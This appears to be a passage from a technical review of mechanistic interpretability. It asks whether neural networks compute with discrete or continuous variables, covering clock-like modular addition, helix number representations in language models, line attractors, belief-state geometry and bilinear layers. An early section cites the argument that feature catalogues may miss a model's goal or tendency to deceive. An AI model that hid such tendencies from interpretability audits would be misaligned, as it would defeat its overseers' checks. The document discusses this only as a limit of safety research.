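In the studies of networks that weren't discrete by design, program extraction was the only method that could clearly fail because a network used graded values, and on some tasks it did. The threshold used for neuron formulas turns any neuron's activations into ones and zeros, and swaps can succeed whether or not a variable is graded. Program extraction is therefore the best evidence of discreteness in the table, but it comes from tiny networks trained on bits and whole numbers.

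### Whether a fixed stock of features is enough

Explanations written as programs also assume that the network has a definite list of variables. Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind giving a personal view, has argued against assuming that all of a network's computation uses a fixed set of features. Smith thinks there is strong evidence that networks represent many things as directions, but doubts that they represent everything this way, with a simple meaning for each direction. If they did, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the network.

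One of Smith's objections is that the world can be divided into simple concepts in more than one way. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds. If a network represents three colours and three shapes, six features are enough, but a large sparse autoencoder may learn nine, one for each coloured shape. Some variables may also have no meaning outside the computation. A program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter, and nobody could identify the counter from the inputs that activate it.

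Smith's deeper objection comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that a system can act on knowledge without storing it as a separate item. The chess program AlphaZero may choose a move because a long search found that it leads to better positions. The system may then have no variable that represents the reasons for the choice. Smith concludes that researchers can't make a model safe just by listing its features and checking each one, since a goal or a tendency to deceive might not be on the list.

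The chess example shows that this is possible, but not that it happens in language models. AlphaZero's designers explicitly added its search procedure, and Smith would be surprised to find a literal search of that kind in a language model's weights. The objection is strongest against anyone who wants a guarantee that nothing is missing. Smith thinks an incomplete list can work well for finding examples of worrying behaviour.

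Whether a network has a complete list of features is a separate issue from whether those features are discrete. A network could have a complete list of features that all vary continuously, or on-off units that don't form a meaningful list. Explaining a network as a program with true-or-false variables assumes both that the list exists and that its features are discrete, so the explanation can fail if either assumption is false.

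The best defence of such programs is that an explanation can be useful without being exactly true. Beckers and colleagues give the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but extremely useful for understanding and controlling them. Smith similarly concedes that one can predict a calculator's answers from the rules of arithmetic even if its internal workings look quite different.

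The defence depends on knowing where the errors are. In the price task, a true-or-false program reduces a thousand possible prices to three cases: below, within and above the range. A tester could then try a few prices from each case and concentrate on those near the limits. But a match of 90% doesn't show which prices cause the other 10% of swaps to fail. If those prices are all within a few cents of a limit, the program is a very good guide to the model. If they are spread evenly over the thousand prices, the tester can't rely on the three cases.

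## Ways of explaining continuous computation

If Alpaca stores how far a price is from each limit, a true-or-false program for the task may be wrong for prices close to a limit. Including the distance in the explanation could fix this. An explanation with continuous variables must still be much simpler than the network, and researchers must still measure its error. They have built such explanations from formulas, the movement of a network's internal state, probabilities and polynomials.

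### Adding numbers as angles

The best-understood example is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and output the remainder after division by 113. The network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, rather than using a lookup table, which would need 12,769 entries.

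On an ordinary clock, nine o'clock is at 270° and five hours are 150°. Together they make 420°, which is the same position as 60°, or two o'clock. The network stores the cosine and sine of each angle rather than the angle itself, so it needs two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 270° and 150°, these give 0.5 and 0.87, the cosine and sine of 60°. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between it and the sum. Two o'clock scores 1, and one o'clock and three o'clock each score 0.87.

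With 113 numbers on the dial, neighbours are only 3.2° apart, and a neighbour of the right answer would score 0.998. The network therefore uses several dials that turn at different speeds. At frequency k, each step of 1 turns the hand by k/113 of a circle, and the score of answer c is

Σ α_k cos(w_k(a + b − c)), with w_k = 2πk/113

where α_k is the weight of each dial. The trained network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. On the first of these dials, an answer that is off by 1 scores only 0.71, but one that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because eight steps take the hand almost exactly once around. On the second dial, the same wrong answer scores −0.99. If all five dials have equal weight, the right answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one scores 1.4.

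The explanation here is a formula, and its error is the difference between its scores and the network's. The formula accounted for 95% of the variance in the network's scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with the formula's, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10^−7 to 4.7 × 10^−8, so the part the formula left out was slightly harmful. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance. These are substitution tests that use a smooth formula instead of fixed levels.

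The inputs are whole numbers, so only 113 positions on each dial occur, and the results don't show how the network would treat positions between them. The advantage over a lookup table is that five weights replace 12,769 entries.

The team also used the formula to explain an abrupt change during training. These networks first memorise their training examples and begin to answer new ones correctly only after around 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this grokking. When the team measured the loss using only the five frequencies, it fell steadily before the jump in accuracy. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports that image-generating networks also learn modular addition through periodic features and trigonometric identities.

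### An MLP that approximates an integral

The identities multiply cosines and sines, but a ReLU neuron can't multiply two of its inputs. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the MLP manages in a related network. It adds numbers modulo 59, and its attention always gives the two numbers equal weight. The MLP therefore receives the average of two points on a circle:

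½(cos ka + cos kb) = cos(k(a − b)/2) · cos(k(a + b)/2)

The same holds for the sines. (From here on, k includes the factor 2π/59.) The average points in the direction of half the sum, so the MLP has to double the angle. Earlier researchers had named this method the "pizza" algorithm to distinguish it from the "clock" algorithm that Nanda and colleagues found. They had confirmed the doubling only by running every input.

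Write s for the half-angle k(a + b)/2, and leave aside the factor cos(k(a − b)/2) for now. Neuron i computes ReLU(cos(s + φ_i)), where φ_i is an angle specific to that neuron. It then adds an amount proportional to cos(kc + 2φ_i) to the score of answer c. The angle on the output side is almost exactly twice the one on the input side, and the neurons' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. Adding up the neurons therefore approximates an integral, as thin rectangles approximate the area under a curve:

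∫ ReLU(cos(s + φ)) cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), for φ from −π to π

To derive this, let u = s + φ. The integral covers a full circle, so the shift doesn't change its limits. The second factor becomes cos(2u − k(a + b − c)), which expands to

cos 2u · cos(k(a + b − c)) + sin 2u · sin(k(a + b − c))

The second term cancels because ReLU(cos u) is the same for u and −u, while sin 2u changes sign. The first term is cos(k(a + b − c)) times the area under cos u cos 2u from −π/2 to π/2, where cos u is positive. That area is 2/3. The result is the same scoring formula as before, which is highest for the right answer.

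Yip and colleagues also bounded the error without running the network on any input. They split ReLU into a linear half, which they could treat separately, and an absolute-value half. For the absolute-value half, the curve's slope never exceeds 2, so at a distance d from a neuron's angle, the rectangle's height is wrong by at most 2d. Adding this up over all the neurons bounds the error for every input at once. For 128 perfectly even neurons, the bound would be 2π²/128, or about 18% of the integral's typical size. The real neurons are less regular, and the bounds for the network's four frequencies were 48% to 70%. The actual errors, which the team found by trying all the inputs, were 3% to 5%. The bounds are loose, but they take far less computation than trying every input, which matters for networks with too many inputs to check.

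The factor cos(k(a − b)/2) is a weakness of the method. When a and b are on opposite sides of the dial, their average is near the centre and barely indicates a direction. A formula that includes this factor explained 86% of the variance in the network's scores, while one without it explained 98%, even though the factor follows from the derivation. This mismatch led the team to find a smaller wave in the same neurons, at twice the main frequency, which supports the right answer when the main wave fades.

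We can use the integral to calculate the effect of rounding these neurons to on or off. If every neuron with a positive input counts as fully on, cos u becomes 1 inside the integral. The area under cos 2u from −π/2 to π/2 is zero, so the answer is lost. If only neurons above half their maximum count as on, the area is 0.87 and the answer remains. But the neglected factor scales all the neurons together, so with a fixed cutoff, for about a third of number pairs, no neuron at a given frequency would be on. On/off neurons could therefore do part of this job with a carefully chosen threshold.

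Of 151 networks that Yip and colleagues trained from different random starts, 100 had matching input and output frequencies in every neuron. In those 100 networks, the errors were below 10% for 82% of the frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) describes how different training settings lead to different mechanisms, and proposes a more abstract account that covers all of them.

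### Addition in language models

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) found similar angles in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B, although these models learn arithmetic from ordinary text and their answers don't wrap around. They tested the models on sums of two numbers below 100. They modelled the vector for a number a as a combination of a itself and its positions on four circles with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100. They call this shape a helix because a line combined with a circle makes a spiral.

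Take 37 + 48. On the dial with period 100, the angles are 133.2° and 172.8°, and their sum of 306° corresponds to 85. On the dial with period 10, they are 252° and 288°, which add up to 180° after a full turn, corresponding to a last digit of 5. If noise shifts the first dial to 83 or 87, the second can still settle the last digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use dials because a single line would be too noisy, just as people prefer decimal digits to a slide rule. (For whole numbers, the dial with period 2 has only two positions, odd and even, so this part of the representation is binary.)

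To test the helix, they ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced the vector for the first number with the helix formula's vector for another number, and measured how much the score of the new answer rose. GPT-J's own vector for that other number raised the score by 8.34 at the best layer, the helix by 7.21, a standard statistical summary with as many dimensions by 6.13, and a polynomial by 3.09. The helix did worse than the statistical summary on three other tasks, including multiplying by 1.5, so it probably doesn't capture everything the model stores about numbers.

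In GPT-J, attention heads copy the two helices to the last token, MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer. When the researchers replaced the inputs of the most important neurons with fitted waves, the model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs. But they couldn't isolate the step that multiplies cosines and sines. The helix for the sum also had less effect in Llama, possibly because its MLPs are gated.

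Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) interpret the same kind of neurons differently. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, they argue that language models add with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules that each raise the scores of some plausible answers. For example, one neuron in Llama 3 8B responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180. They assigned a neuron to a rule if the prompts that activated it most strongly overlapped enough with the prompts that fit the rule, and could classify 91% of the most important neurons this way. Deleting all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the prompts that fit it by 29 percentage points on average, from 95%.

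A neuron whose input varies as a wave can seem to follow a discrete rule if a threshold sets its negative values to zero. Suppose the input follows a cosine with period 10 that peaks when the sum ends in 5. The neuron's activation is 1 for those sums, 0.81 for sums ending in 4 or 6, 0.31 for sums ending in 3 or 7, and zero for the rest. Someone who looks only at the prompts that activate it most will label it "the answer ends in 5". The wave and the rule could therefore both describe the same neuron, though a wave with a short period is a poor description of a neuron that responds only to sums between 150 and 180.

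Nikankin and colleagues' analysis of wrong answers suggests that the strength of heuristic neurons' contributions matters. Prompts that Llama got wrong matched more of these neurons, on average, than prompts it got right, but the neurons' total contribution to the right answer's score was slightly lower. Counting the rules that apply would therefore have predicted the errors badly.

The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues accept that waves are part of the mechanism, and Kantamneni and Tegmark accept that the clock may be one method among several. There is good evidence that models represent numbers with waves, but much weaker evidence that they add with a single clean algorithm. A useful test would be to replace the same neurons' activations first with fitted waves and then with on/off rules, and compare how much each replacement worsens the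 model's performance.

### Networks as moving states

Formulas like these describe a single pass from input to output. For a network that updates a state many times, it is often easier to explain where the state goes. If h is the state and F the update for some fixed input, a fixed point is a state h* that the update leaves unchanged:

F(h*) = h*

Near a fixed point, the update approximately multiplies a small deviation from that point by a matrix. Along certain directions, this only scales the deviation by a constant, called an eigenvalue. The deviation shrinks if the eigenvalue is smaller than 1 in absolute value and grows if it is larger. An eigenvalue of 0.9 leaves 0.5% of a deviation after 50 steps, while 0.999 leaves 95%. A line attractor is a row of fixed points with an eigenvalue close to 1 along the row and smaller ones in every other direction.

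*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics* (Maheswaranathan et al., 2019) reports an approximate line attractor in recurrent networks trained to classify reviews as positive or negative. The state's position along the line stores the evidence so far. If "good" moves the state by +1 and "awful" moves it by −2, the two words together move it by −1. Neutral words leave it where it is. A machine with only two states, "positive" and "negative", couldn't weigh the two words against each other.

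The same idea extends to more categories. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) describes how the resting states fill a triangle when there are three topics, and the equivalent shape in N − 1 dimensions when there are N.

Words such as "not" modify other words only briefly. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) studied a small network on an artificial task where "extremely" strengthens the next word and "not" reverses the meaning of the next four. Besides the slow direction along the line, the network had directions in which deviations died away quickly, and these carried the effects of the two modifiers. The explanation consists of a few directions and a speed for each. Its error is the difference between the state it predicts and the state the network reaches. The approximation holds only near the fixed points, and a numerical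 search for them can miss some.

Transformers are harder to describe this way because each layer has its own weights, so there is no single update to repeat. Fernando and Guitchounts (2025), in *Transformer Dynamics*, nevertheless treated the layers of Llama 3.1 8B as moments in time. They moved the residual stream to various points in a low-dimensional view and followed it through the next 12 half-layers. When they moved it in the first layer or in layer 7, it went back towards its original position. When they moved it in later layers, it went in a consistent direction, but not back towards where it started. They call the result preliminary, and a return in a few dimensions doesn't guarantee a return in all 4,096.

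Researchers can also follow a network's state from token to token. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), Llama 3.2 reads samples from a probability distribution and predicts new samples well after seeing about 100. Its activations for different distributions lie on curved surfaces, and when the distribution changes, the activations move to match the new one.

### Beliefs as positions

In that experiment the model's state represents a guess about a hidden cause. For some tasks, probability theory gives the best possible guess exactly. Suppose a machine is in state A or state B. At each step it stays in its current state with probability 0.9, and a sensor then reports the state correctly with probability 0.8. An observer who starts with no information gives A a probability of 0.5. If the sensor reports A, the probability rises to 0.80. The machine may then switch, which lowers it to

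0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74

A second report of A raises it again:

0.74 × 0.8 / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.92

Rounding these beliefs to 0 or 1 would cause large errors. After the first report, the rounded belief is 1, so the observer expects another report of A with a probability of 74%, when the correct figure is 64%. The error becomes much larger when two reports of B follow the two reports of A. The exact belief falls to 0.56 and then to 0.23. The rounded belief falls from 1 to 0.90 when the observer allows for a possible switch, then to 0.69 when the sensor reports B, and then rounds back up to 1. This repeats at every later report of B, so the rounded belief would return to 1 however many times the sensor reported B.

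The machine has only two states, but the best way to track it uses a continuous variable. The accuracy lost by rounding that variable depends on the sensor. If the sensor is right 99% of the time, the observer's belief just after a report is always above 0.91 or below 0.09, and an observer that rounds its belief switches correctly.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for such beliefs in small transformers trained on the output of hidden Markov models. These are machines that move at random between a few hidden states and emit a token at each step. If η lists the observer's probabilities for the states, and T^(x) is a table of the chances of moving from each state to each other one while emitting token x, the new belief is

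η′ = ηT^(x) / (the sum of the entries of ηT^(x))

For a machine with three hidden states, each belief is a point in a triangle. The possible beliefs about one such machine, called Mess3, form a fractal. The team used linear regression to find a plane in the network's 64-dimensional residual stream, and the activations projected onto this plane reproduced the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training. When the team shuffled the beliefs so that each activation was paired with the wrong one, the regression did not recover the fractal.

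Another machine allowed only 36 distinct beliefs, so the theory specifies in advance whether the ideal variable is continuous or has a fixed number of values. Several of these beliefs give the same next-token prediction, but distances between the network's representations followed distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) much better than differences in next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). This geometry was clear only when the researchers combined all the layers, and they didn't show how the network updates its beliefs. In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) also predicted the attention patterns and found that attention heads carry out a limited version of the update for many tokens in parallel.

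A linear readout can recover beliefs about a hidden state even when the network hasn't learned to compute them. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026), Abdullah X trained small transformers on machines with four hidden states and varied how clearly the tokens revealed the state. A linear readout recovered the beliefs well, but it did about as well on untrained transformers, because recent tokens already contain much of the information and even random weights pass it on.

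X also tested a discrete description by sorting the activations into four clusters, one per hidden state, and replacing an activation with the centre of a chosen cluster. When tokens revealed the state clearly, this moved the model's predictions towards those for the chosen state. Their KL divergence from the ideal predictions, which is zero for identical distributions, fell from 0.785 to 0.323. When tokens revealed little, the sequence of clusters was no better than random labels for recovering how the machine moves between states. As in the sensor example, the four clusters were useful only where beliefs would be nearly certain.

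Large models seem to form such beliefs without special training. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave six open models long strings of letters from 40 hidden Markov models. After thousands of letters, a linear readout recovered the correct beliefs with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99 at the best layer. When the researchers moved an activation to a different belief, the model's predictions shifted to match it, while moving it to a random belief had no such effect. Given X's results with untrained networks, these interventions are better evidence than the R² scores. But part of a belief is the next-token prediction itself, and it is still unclear whether the rest influences later tokens. The team also chose hidden Markov models whose output the language models could predict well.

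*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) moves closer to ordinary language by hiding an eight-state variable in generated text. The trained model's beliefs were a noisier version of the ideal observer's.

The most direct test of intermediate values comes from *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026), which trained transformers on sequences produced by two simulated agents that respond to each other. The network stored its beliefs about each agent in a separate part of the residual stream. Replacing the belief about one agent with a different one moved the predictions about 98% of the way to the correct ones for the new belief. Mixing the old and new beliefs in various proportions produced intermediate predictions, as one would expect of a graded variable but not of a switch. This didn't work for every process they tried.

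Separate beliefs also take fewer dimensions. If each agent has three states and the second agent has three possible actions, a joint belief takes 26 dimensions, while separate ones take 10. However, a major limitation of the approach is that researchers have to know the process that produced the data. Nobody can write down the hidden states behind ordinary text, and Shai and colleagues expect that a full belief about them would need more dimensions than the residual stream has.

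### Layers that are exact polynomials

A different strategy is to change the network so that its weights are easier to analyse. A bilinear layer computes two weighted sums for each neuron and multiplies them:

g(x) = (Wx) ⊙ (Vx)

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. This is a gated layer like SwiGLU, but without the curved Swish function on the gate. Any output of the layer is a sum of products of pairs of inputs, which one can write as xᵀQx, where the table Q contains one number for each pair and comes directly from the weights. A standard method called eigendecomposition then rewrites the output as

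λ₁(e₁ · x)² + λ₂(e₂ · x)² + …

Each e is a direction in the input, and each λ is the strength of its effect on the output. For example, the product of two inputs is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

For inputs of 0 and 1, this computes AND. Unlike the ReLU formula for AND, it also multiplies graded inputs correctly, so two features at 0.5 give 0.25. A bilinear layer could also compute the trigonometric identities exactly, with four neurons per frequency, if the two numbers are in separate input dimensions. The ReLU network needed a whole MLP to approximate them.

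*Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (Pearce, Dooms and colleagues, 2024) found that a few directions often capture most of what a bilinear layer computes, in toy tasks, image classifiers and language models. Keeping all the terms reproduces the layer exactly, so any error comes from the terms a researcher drops. The analysis uses only the weights, so unlike a sparse autoencoder, it doesn't depend on a sample of inputs. The earlier *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) gives this as a main reason to prefer weight-based analysis. It also found that weight decay and adding noise during training made the directions easier to interpret.

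The method requires a model trained with bilinear layers. Pearce and colleagues report that these layers perform competitively and can replace the usual activation functions, but the analysis doesn't carry over exactly to existing models. A SwiGLU neuron is close to bilinear when its gate is wide open and very different when the gate is shut. Low-degree polynomials were also a poor fit for the nonlinear part of GPT-2 Small's later MLPs. Each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so after 12 layers the degree can reach 4,096, even without counting attention. In practice, the simple form therefore describes one layer at a time.

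### Combining a choice with a value

Many computations contain both a discrete choice and a continuous value. A hybrid account can describe them as

y = f_s(z)

where s takes a few values, z varies continuously, and each f_s is a simple formula. The on/off pattern of a ReLU layer, for example, selects one linear map from many. The additive mixture of manifolds described by Bhalla and colleagues has the same structure, since a concept is either present or absent, and its position on its curve can vary continuously.

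Suppose words have positive strengths z, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and "not" precedes half of them and reverses their effect, so the output is z or −z. An account that uses only the strength explains none of the variance in the output, because z and −z average to zero. An account that uses only the presence of "not" predicts 0.5 or −0.5 and explains 75%. A hybrid account that uses both explains all of it. Someone who can accept leaving 25% of the variance unexplained could therefore omit the strength.

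A good fit alone doesn't justify the discrete part of an explanation. Ten straight lines, each covering an equal piece of the smooth curve x² between 0 and 1, can fit it with an error of at most 0.00125, even though x² contains no switch. Sparse autoencoders can also divide a smooth curve into artificial pieces. Bhalla and colleagues point out that different training runs can divide the same curve differently, which may be why the features change from run to run. If retraining the autoencoder moves the boundaries, they probably aren't in the network.

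A hybrid account is warranted when the output depends discretely on the choice s and continuously on the value z. Rounding s to its levels, with z unchanged, should keep the behaviour within the stated error, while rounding z to a few levels should push it outside. If a researcher moves s gradually from one level to another, the output should show two plateaus with a jump between them. If s is fixed and z moves, the output should change smoothly.

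The weekday ring in Llama 3.1 8B meets some of these conditions, with the day as s and the distance from the centre of the ring as a possible z. But no one has yet shown that later layers use that distance, so the simpler account with seven levels is better supported.
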